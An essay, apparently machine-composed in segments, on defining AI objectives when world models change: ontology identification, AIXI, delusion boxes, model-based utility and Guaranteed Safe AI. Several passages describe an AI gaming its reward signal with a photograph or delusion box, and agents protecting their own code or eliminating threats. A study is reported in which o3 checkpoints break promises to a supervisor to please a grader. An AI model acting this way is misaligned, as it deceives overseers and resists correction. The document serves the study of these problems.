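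Putnam thought that what counts as the same kind of thing can depend on context. He thought that if we found silicon-based animals on Mars that looked just like tigers, they would be tigers for some purposes and not for others. Reinikainen disagrees, and would not count them as tigers even if zoos were happy to display them. Shapiro and Roberts are closer to Putnam. They note that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges, and see no reason why scientific purposes should always take priority.

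Philosophers disagree about whether natural kinds have a hidden nature to find. Putnam (1970) observes in *Is Semantics Possible* that any definition of a natural kind would embody a theory of the world. *Externalism without Essentialism* goes further, arguing that the idea of kinds with essences doesn't fit the way scientists classify things, and that without it Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth loses its support. Kuukkanen (2010) finds in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn successfully challenged Putnam's reliance on shared essences.

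Sometimes the samples have nothing relevant in common. Reinikainen thinks "witch" fails to refer because the people accused of witchcraft were merely unlucky and shared no distinctive nature. A related problem affects Tegmark's AI, whose programmers had no sample of a soul to point to.

Artefacts are harder to define than gold, which is one reason a goal about a substance such as diamond looks easier to define than one about paperclips. Putnam extended his view to words like "pencil", arguing that if the "pencils" on Twin Earth turned out to be organisms, they would not be pencils. That may be right, but it doesn't tell us what makes something a pencil. We call both wooden and plastic ones pencils, even though their microstructures differ.

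Reinikainen suggests that maker, design, materials and function unite a kind of artefact. These usually go together in the clips on our desks, so nobody has to decide which matters. The machine's clips could have the same design and materials as the scanned one, but they would have a different maker, and no function once the paper and the people were gone. To decide whether these copies count, the machine would have to know what the people who scanned the original clip wanted it for, not just examine the clip more closely.

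## How much of the world must an objective describe?

No agent can model the whole world, because every agent is part of the world it acts in. A complete model would have to include the agent, and an agent can't store a complete copy of itself and still have room for everything else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to show the difference this makes. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and made of the same kinds of parts.

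AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, considers every environment a computer program could produce. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that because no computer program could be AIXI, a world that contains a second AIXI may not be among those the first one considers.

Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might still know the exact laws of physics and how the universe began, since these could take up little space. But the agent could work out only roughly what follows from them, so it would have a complete description of the world and still not know whether there was a clip in the tray.

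An agent can also predict well when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. If it initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/1,000, its predictions will never fall more than about 10 bits behind that hypothesis in total. (Falling one bit behind means giving what happened half the probability that the hypothesis gave it.) But this guarantee covers only observations. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's estimates of latent variables may still be bad. The clip in the tray is a latent variable, so a machine could predict its camera's pictures very well and still be wrong about the clips.

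### Sorting the states

An objective doesn't need a complete model either. The workshop's objective depends on only one of the three questions. It sorts the eight states into two groups: 1, 2, 5 and 6, which have a clip in the tray, and 3, 4, 7 and 8, which don't. A sorting that puts every state in exactly one group is a *partition*. Someone who had never noticed the lamp or the wire could write down the same objective. With 100 more yes-or-no questions, the workshop would have about 10<sup>31</sup> states, but the objective would still sort them into two groups.

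The machine needs information about the wire and the lamp to carry out the objective, but the designers don't have to mention them to define it. But leaving a fact out of a utility function sets its value to zero. Suppose the lamp is keeping some seedlings alive, and the machine can raise its chance of bending a clip successfully from 90% to 90.0001% by diverting the lamp's electricity to its arm. The machine will turn off the lamp. If the designers had given a lit lamp a value of even 0.001, the machine would have left it on, because diverting the electricity adds only 0.000001 to the expected utility.

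Designers who have no opinion about the lamp could leave some comparisons open. For example, they could rank a clip with the lamp on above no clip with the lamp off, but not say whether a clip with the lamp off is better than no clip with the lamp on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists accept incomplete preferences like these if they can be completed without breaking any requirement of rationality. But leaving that comparison open would give the machine no instruction for the one case in which the lamp matters.

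A partition can also be too coarse for the thing the designers do care about. Suppose they want a clip because they may have loose papers in the office next door. A clip is worth 10 to them if there are papers and 2, as a spare, if there aren't. "Clip in the tray" covers both cases, so any single value the table gives it will be wrong in at least one of them. This differs from the seedlings example, where the machine ignored a separate good but the table's value for a clip was still correct.

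### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage contrasted the small world in which a person makes a particular decision with the *grand world*, which includes everything that might matter to them. Each state of the small world is a group of grand-world states, just as "clip in the tray" is a group of four rows. A result that looks final in the small world, such as the machine getting a clip, is therefore still a gamble in the grand world, because it remains uncertain whether anyone has papers for the clip.

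Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, although modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. Savage could not give general rules for choosing a suitable small world, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give a partial answer. They consider somebody who is aware of only some of the relevant facts and choices, and ask when this person's best choice would still be part of the best plan for someone who was aware of them all. They find two conditions that are jointly sufficient. The first concerns values. If v is the utility of the part of the world the person considers, and w is the utility of the rest, the total utility must have the form

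u = v + w + k × v × w

where k is a constant, and 1 + kv and 1 + kw are always positive. The second condition is that the events the person considers are statistically independent of the ones they leave out.

If k = 0, the two parts simply add up. The omitted part then contributes the same expected amount whatever the person chooses within the small world, so it can't change the ranking, and the second condition is unnecessary. If k is not 0, the equation is equivalent to

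1 + ku = (1 + kv) × (1 + kw)

The omitted part now multiplies the value of the considered part by a positive number. This can't turn a good outcome into a bad one, but it can make an outcome count for more in some circumstances than in others, so independence matters.

Suppose a workshop can install either a solar-powered machine, which makes a clip on sunny days, or a water-powered one, which makes a clip on rainy days. There is a 60% chance of sun, so the solar machine looks better, with an expected 0.6 clips a day against 0.4. But the designers have left out the office upstairs, where a clip is worth twice as much on busy days. If busy days are equally common in sun and rain, both machines' values rise by the same proportion and the solar machine is still better. If the office is busy exactly when it rains, the water-powered machine is better, because it is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the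 solar machine is still worth 0.6.

*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* finds that if gambles in different small worlds are not independent, Savage's axioms imply that people should follow a more complicated rule than maximising expected utility within each small world. Choices that look irrational in a small world may therefore be rational in the grand world.

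The first condition also restricts how utility can depend on the number of clips. Grant and Quiggin's example is a person who always takes the same attitude to a gamble for money, however much money they already have. A machine whose utility is simply the number of clips also meets the condition. The bounded utility n/(n + 100), which guaranteed a finite expected value in the St Petersburg game, does not. With that function, a chance of making 90 clips was better than 60 clips for certain only if the chance was at least 0.79, but that calculation assumed there were no other clips. If there are already 1,000 in a drawer, the threshold falls to 0.68. A machine with a 75% chance of making 90 clips should therefore take the certain 60 if the drawer is empty and the gamble if it holds 1,000, so bounding the utility made the objective depend on more of the world.

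Grant and Quiggin also assume that the choices a person considers have no effect on the consequences that person leaves out. This is reasonable in their example of someone buying flood insurance, but false for a maximiser that melts down the cars outside to make clips. An objective that works well for a machine confined to a workbench may therefore fail for a more powerful machine, even if both understand it the same way, because the more powerful one can affect things the designers had no reason to mention.

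### Values without complete worlds

In Savage's theory, utilities belong to consequences, which are distinct from both states and acts. Richard Jeffrey's theory attaches values to propositions instead, and these can describe any of the three: "there is a clip in the tray", "it is raining" or "I bend the wire". The value of a proposition is its *desirability*, which measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If exactly one of several possibilities S is true, the desirability of a proposition X is

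des(X) = Σ<sub>S</sub> P(S | X) × des(X and S)

The desirability of X is the average desirability of X together with each possibility, weighted by how likely that possibility is if X is true.

Let X be "there is a clip in the tray", and let the two possibilities be that there are papers next door or that there are none. As before, a clip is worth 10 if there are papers and 2 if there aren't. A coil of wire is worth 5 either way.

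| Probability of papers, given a clip | Desirability of a clip | Desirability of the wire | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 | 5 | clip |
| 0.25 | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 | 5 | wire |

The designers care about the same things in both rows, and only the probability has changed. A clip is better than the wire if the probability of papers is above 3/8. If designers write "clip = 9.2, wire = 5" into a machine, they also build in their belief that there is a 90% chance of papers, and the machine will keep using that probability after it stops being correct. The machine might even cause the change. A new clip usually means that somebody has papers to hold when people are making the clips, but a maximiser might already have burned the papers.

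Jeffrey's equation also shows when a coarse valuation is safe. If a clip is equally desirable with or without papers, the probabilities don't affect its overall desirability. The eight-state table was adequate for a designer who just wanted a clip in the tray, because no other detail changed what the clip was worth.

Jeffrey's theory suits an agent that is part of its world, because it treats propositions about what the agent will do like any other propositions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, doesn't force agents to consider things they take to be impossible. In Savage's theory, an agent must have preferences about any way of assigning consequences to states, including an act that guarantees a clip even in a world without metal. But Jeffrey's theory has a drawback. In the version for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave axioms,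 an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Notes to Decision Theory*. We may therefore be unable to tell from an agent's choices alone what it believes and what it values.

Demski uses this framework in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue that an agent can have preferences without a utility function over complete worlds. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, which assumes that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that an agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and that a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. On this view, if a world is a list of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must include a way of detecting beauty in that list.

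Demski starts instead with what the agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from what it perceives, so it can attach values directly to propositions about tables. There need not be any proposition that describes a complete world, meaning one that settles every question. In fact, the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that more detail can always be added. The agent only has to evaluate the propositions it considers and keep its valuations consistent.

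His objection to computability uses the example of an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A computer that reads a record of the agent's life day by day can award 10 as soon as it finds a press. But if there is no press, it can never stop reading and award −10, so this utility function is not computable. The agent can still use probabilities to act on it. Suppose it initially believes there is a 1/2 chance that it will never press the button, a 1/4 chance that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, this falls to −3.3, and after the second, to −6. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

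Demski concedes that this example is easy because waiting has no benefit. The method he favours allows any expectations that a clever bettor couldn't easily exploit. If waiting had a benefit, an agent using this method might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would eventually press it.

A reviewer on LessWrong accepts that defining preferences over physical configurations is a real problem, but sees only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's framework. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirability after an observation. The reviewer also doubts that we need utilities that no computer can calculate, and points to another theory that addresses the problem while keeping utility functions.

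"A clip, with papers next door" is itself a coarse proposition, and its value of 10 may depend on whether anyone will ever read the papers. Adding detail fixes the value only once further details stop affecting it, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't guarantee that they ever will. An agent therefore doesn't need complete worlds, but its designers can't assume that the values they give it are independent of what it believes.

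### Writing the model down

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, take a more practical approach. They accept that most useful requirements refer to a world model, and propose to make that model explicit. Their proposal divides the work between three components:

- The world model predicts what would happen as a result of the AI's outputs.
- The safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which of these effects are acceptable.
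- The verifier checks the AI or its plan against the other two, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

The AI can remain a black box, but people need to be able to inspect the model of the world and the specification. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose the workshop's specification requires at least a 0.99 probability that a clip is in the tray after four steps. The AI proposes to fetch, bend, fetch and bend again. The verifier calculates that both attempts fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it approves the plan. If bending in fact works only one time in ten, the plan succeeds 19% of the time. The proof is correct only for the model, which overstates how often bending works.

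Dalrymple and colleagues state that the world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and where people use the system. Designers would need to model relatively little of the world to guarantee that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. They would need a very detailed model to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts. The specification must also be something the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to do more once it has done so. A specification could therefore include "make at least 50 clips" but not "make as many clips as possible".

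One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model has at least a 99% chance of meeting it in reality over 10 steps. Over 1,000 steps, however, the guarantee falls to 37%, and someone still has to justify the 0.1% figure. The proposal therefore includes monitors that look for signs that the model is wrong, a backup controller, and limits on how long the AI operates before another check.

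They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing. Even if every capable agent contains a world model, people may not be able to read it, and a model good enough for carrying out a plan may omit the side effects that a safety specification has to cover. Their remaining reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets other people examine them.

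People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. This needs no accurate theory of human behaviour, but the set may be so wide that it rules out every useful plan, or so narrow that it omits something a person actually does.

Specifications are also hard to write. "Harm" is vague, and an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They suggest that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can choose between them.

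The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

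The programme has since narrowed its applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and climate models as later possibilities, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

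A useful software specification can leave out nearly all of the world. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That theorem doesn't depend on who uses the file or why. Security requires a larger model that includes what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the software proofs had left out.

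## Can an agent do without a world model?

The objectives discussed so far rank states of the world, so designers need some list of those states before they can write the objective. If a better world model replaces the list, the objective may have to change too. Designers could try to avoid this by defining the objective on the agent's observations. An objective defined on camera images, for example, would still be defined if the agent changed its beliefs about the world that produced them. Designers could also build an agent with no explicit world model, so there would be no model to replace.

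### An objective made of rewards

AIXI has an *observation-based objective*. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, part of which is a reward between 0 and 1. Its only aim is to maximize its total reward up to some horizon. To predict the rewards, AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so a 10-bit program counts for eight times as much as a 13-bit one. When a new observation arrives, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

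No computer can run AIXI, because the weighted sum over all those programs is uncomputable. Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent can get higher rewards in one environment without getting lower rewards in another. But an agent that starts with some knowledge of a particular environment can still do better there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI.

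One of the remaining programs might track particles, and another might track something nobody has a name for. AIXI doesn't have to find a paperclip in either of them, since it needs only the reward that each program outputs. De Blanc pointed out that this sidesteps ontological crises, because the possible sequences of observations are one part of an agent's ontology that never changes. AIXI still uses infinitely many world models for prediction, but its objective doesn't refer to anything in them.

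### Photographs and delusion boxes

Suppose an engineer gives the workshop machine one point for every picture that shows a clip. This objective is definite, the machine can always evaluate it, and it will mean the same thing after any change of world model. It also matches the utility column in the table except in rows 2 and 6, where there is a clip in the tray but the lamp is off.

In a variation of this example, a photograph of a clip is within reach of the arm, and the machine can hold it in front of the lens. The lamp is on, the bench and the tray are empty, and there are ten steps left. If the machine fetches wire and bends it, trying again whenever it spoils the wire, it can expect about 8.8 points. If it holds up the photograph immediately, it gets 10. A machine that hasn't yet learned how the photograph affects its pictures will keep making clips. Once its world model improves enough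 to predict this effect, it will hold up the photograph instead, so its behaviour gets worse even though its objective hasn't changed.

De Blanc rejected observation-based objectives because people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. De Blanc wanted to put the changes themselves into the utility function, rather than rely on an external system that the agent might manipulate.

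Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalise the photograph to a *delusion box*, meaning anything that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. At each step the agent sends the box a program, and the box applies it to whatever the rest of the environment outputs. They compare four agents modelled on AIXI:

- A reward-seeking agent makes the box output the maximum reward.
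- A goal-seeking agent, which tries to observe some particular thing as soon as possible, makes the box display it.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation, makes the box output something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, will not use the box consistently, because the box hides the part of the world it still has to learn about.

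The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects without using it. Trying to use the box brings at least p per step. Not using it brings at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward whenever there is no box. So the agent uses the box once

p > 1/(2 − r)

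if not earlier. The workshop machine can expect about 0.88 points per step from making clips, so it will reach for the photograph by the time it is 89% sure that this will work. If it could expect only 0.5 points per step, 67% would be enough.

A machine that spends its time looking at a photograph may still be dangerous, because it might act to stop somebody from taking the photograph away. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before using the box, for example by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

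### Do real systems pursue the score?

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in either case.

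*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks where it had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

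They did this with an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) of OpenAI's o3:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises in the second column, where the documents said that the leadership preferred finishing the task, and it often mentioned the grader's preference in its written reasoning. A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would have broken more promises there.

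Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before and after other training had taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

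These o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that OpenAI released. They also don't show that a high score is the model's final goal, because a model that satisfied its grader to protect some other goal from further training could produce the same result. But the developers specified the objective as a score, and the late checkpoint acted on its beliefs about that score even when they conflicted with what the developers wanted.

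### Scoring the world model

People often care about things they can't currently observe. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of two or more dogs that are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen. Their owner judges that they are reasonably happy by consulting a mental model, not by looking at them. Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should do the same, in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

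u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model that best explains it, and z is a sequence of hidden states the environment might have gone through. The agent works out how good each possible sequence would be and weights that value by the sequence's probability.

In the workshop, a machine of this kind gains nothing by putting the photograph in front of the lens. If it bends the wire once with the photograph there, its model gives a probability of 0.9 that the tray holds a clip, so the utility is 0.9. Every picture shows a clip, but the model predicts that the pictures would show one even if the tray were empty, so they provide no evidence about what is in the tray.

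Hibbard goes further, with examples in which the agent does better by leaving its observations intact. In one, the agent can see a switch that resets to a random position every four steps, and it scores a point whenever its last action matches the current position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and it averages 0.5.

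This reason applies only when looking helps. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment has no further need to observe it. The workshop isn't deterministic, but the machine there can alternate fetching and bending without looking, because bending does nothing once a clip is in the tray.

An agent might instead rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't if nothing else can alter its code and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent evaluates any rewrite with its current utility function, so an agent that values making clips would rate a version of itself that stopped making them as worse.

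Hibbard acknowledges a drawback of the proposal. The designers don't know what model the agent will learn, so they can't write the utility function in the model's terms. They have to supply a description, such as a text or some images, for the agent to match to something in the model later. The description may match nothing or several things, and the match may change as the agent continues to learn. The proposal therefore reintroduces the problem of finding clips inside a learned model, which AIXI avoids.

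Defining utility on states of the world does not by itself guarantee that an agent won't delude itself. "The picture shows a clip" is also a fact about the world, so a utility function on states could reward it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world and is highest when the agent deludes itself. Hibbard replied that model-based utility functions are different in spirit. That seems fair, but it means that protection against self-delusion depends on choosing the right part of the model as well as on using a model.

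Wyeth and Hutter keep AIXI's basic design but let the agent maximise any continuous utility function on histories, partly so that users could specify what it pursues. Hibbard's functions use a model to assign a utility to each history, so they fit this framework if the agent discounts the future enough. The framework doesn't determine which histories contain clips.

Even an objective about observations can be incomplete. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output after a while, and somebody has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If a break is treated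 as death, with no further reward, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3.

A break in a program's output might instead mean only that the program makes no further predictions. One cautious rule is then to assume the lowest possible reward from that point on. In this example the lowest reward is 1, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3, and the ranking reverses. The two readings give the same result if the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such a break tends to coincide with the agent's death.

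### Agents with no explicit model

All these agents use a world model to predict what their actions will do. A *model-free* agent learns which actions work without explicitly learning to predict their effects. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise this way, because "the world is its own best model". If so, perhaps an agent could pursue an objective without an ontology that might become obsolete.

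Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent can't do without a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. It receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences ("fetch wire, then make a clip, then turn off the lamp"), and sequences can be combined as alternatives ("do this sequence or that one").

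Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The *goal depth* n is the length of the longest sequence it can handle. The *failure rate* d is the largest fraction by which its probability of achieving a goal can fall below the best possible agent's, for any goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with d = 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

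The proof uses either-or goals to extract probabilities from the agent's choices. It can be applied to the workshop if the machine has a full view of the room and an extra action that empties the tray. Suppose the machine's goal is *either* to wait first and then have at most k of its next 20 attempts at bending succeed, *or* to switch the lamp first and then have more than k succeed. The machine can't change how often bending works, so its best option is to choose the more likely alternative, and its first action reveals which one it chose.

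Bending works nine times in ten. For k = 17, the probability of more than 17 successes in 20 tries is 68%, so a perfect machine begins by switching the lamp. For k = 18, the probability of at most 18 successes is 61%, so it begins by waiting. Its choice changes at 18 out of 20, which gives an estimate of 0.9 for bending's success rate. If bending worked one time in ten, the choice would change at 2 out of 20. Anyone who can set the machine goals and watch its first action can therefore estimate how often bending succeeds without looking inside the machine. The same procedure works for every other action and state.

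Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability of some transition, the estimate differs from it by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that never falls short (d = 0), the error bound is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about a hundred times the depth. Greater depth can also offset an agent's failures. With d = 0.5, the bound rises to 0.14 at n = 51 and falls back to 0.1 at n = 101.

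The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. If the machine's arm catches fire once in every 1,000 bends, the error bound at n = 51 and d = 0 is about 0.006. That is six times the true probability, so the theorem doesn't ensure that the agent has learned that fires happen.

The guarantee also requires that the agent never fail completely at any goal, which is a demanding condition. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All these agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as long as the agents did well on average.

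The result is different for agents that pursue only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probability in question is, so the policy gives no information about that probability. In the workshop example, suppose there is wire on the bench and the goal is to have a clip in the tray at the next step. The machine should bend the wire whether this works nine times in ten or once in ten, because no other action could produce a clip in time.

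The theorem covers only agents that see everything and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that may choose at random, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is larger and the failure rate has to be below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to answer every either-or question would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, even though its answers would reveal nothing about the world.

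The extension to partial observation is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the agent to know where it is. If it moves at random for long enough, it will reach the right state and take the right action as often as necessary. It only has to know which alternative is more likely before it starts, and it may achieve the goal without realising it.

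This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred to observations instead, and every state looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those probabilities from the policy. An observation-based objective can therefore reduce what an agent needs to know about the world, but only by making the facts it doesn't know irrelevant to its success.

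### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues take the list of states as given. In the workshop example, their procedure recovers the numbers in the grids but not the eight rows. Whoever sets the goals must already be able to specify "a state with a clip in the tray", and the agent must interpret that phrase the same way. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents to check whether their plans are safe, which would help with proposals like Dalrymple and colleagues'. But somebody would first have to supply the states, and for an agent that acts in the real world, supplying them may be harder than extracting the model.

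The theorem also concerns agents that can pursue many goals. A machine built only to put a clip in the tray could alternate between fetching and bending for ever. This policy is right whether bending usually works or usually fails, so we can't infer from it which is true. The theorem doesn't show that designers need a world model to *state* a goal, either. The workshop's utility column used none of the probabilities. A general agent's policy must contain the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the agent uses it to plan.

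### Keeping only what planning needs

An agent with a single reward to maximise can make do with a much poorer model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a model's limited capacity should be used for what planning needs. Two models are *value equivalent* if a planner's calculations give the same results with either one, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions that estimate future reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) studies a version that compares the expected total reward of each policy. Its main result, as summarised in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment.

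Suppose that the machine gets a reward of 1 for each finished clip, which then falls into a bin, and that bending produces a clip nine times in ten but always uses up the wire. A model in which bending always brings a reward of exactly 0.9 gives every policy the same expected total reward as the real process does, so the machine can plan well with it. The model can also leave out the lamp, as long as the planner considers only policies that ignore it. The model then includes the wire and the rewards but no clips.

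The false certainty would matter if the designers cared about risk, because a guaranteed reward of 0.9 is less risky than a 90% chance of 1. *Distributional Model Equivalence* extends the approach to risk-sensitive agents, which need a model that captures more than average rewards.

A value-equivalent model doesn't need to represent clips because something outside it, such as the camera and the engineer's scoring program, detects them and gives the reward. The designers have to choose the objective first, and the machine then learns a model to suit it. If they later decide that only clips strong enough to hold paper should count, they can't express this in a model that contains only wire and rewards. They have to change the reward signal, and the machine has to learn from experience how often bending wire produces a clip that strong.

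## What happens to an objective when the world model changes?

A machine whose objective is about paperclips, rather than pictures or rewards, faces an ontological crisis if its new world model contains nothing that counts as a paperclip. Most work on this problem uses diamonds as its example because they are much easier to define than paperclips.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky chose diamond to show that giving a machine a goal is hard even when the goal is simple. In his definition, a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, added up over the time they stay bonded. An early version mistakenly said three, which would have led a machine to make graphite, until a reader pointed out the error. Yudkowsky considered programming a machine to pursue this goal an open problem, even with vast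 computing power.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky founded, describes two obstacles. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since something could be more basic than quarks. Even if we do, we may be unable to find the diamonds in the machine's world model.

AIXI shows how serious the second obstacle can be. Designers can interpret the output of the programs it uses for prediction, but a program could produce that output by any internal process. One program might simulate a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict the camera's pictures. To count diamonds using that program, a utility function would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there is around AIXI. No general rule can do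 this for an arbitrary program. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the things an objective was meant to be about inside a world model that nobody designed.

Designers could instead limit the agent to hypotheses they understand. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms, as a nineteenth-century chemist might have. Each hypothesis lists the atoms by atomic number, with a 6 for carbon, and gives each atom a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts every 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s. This function works in every hypothesis because they all use the same format.

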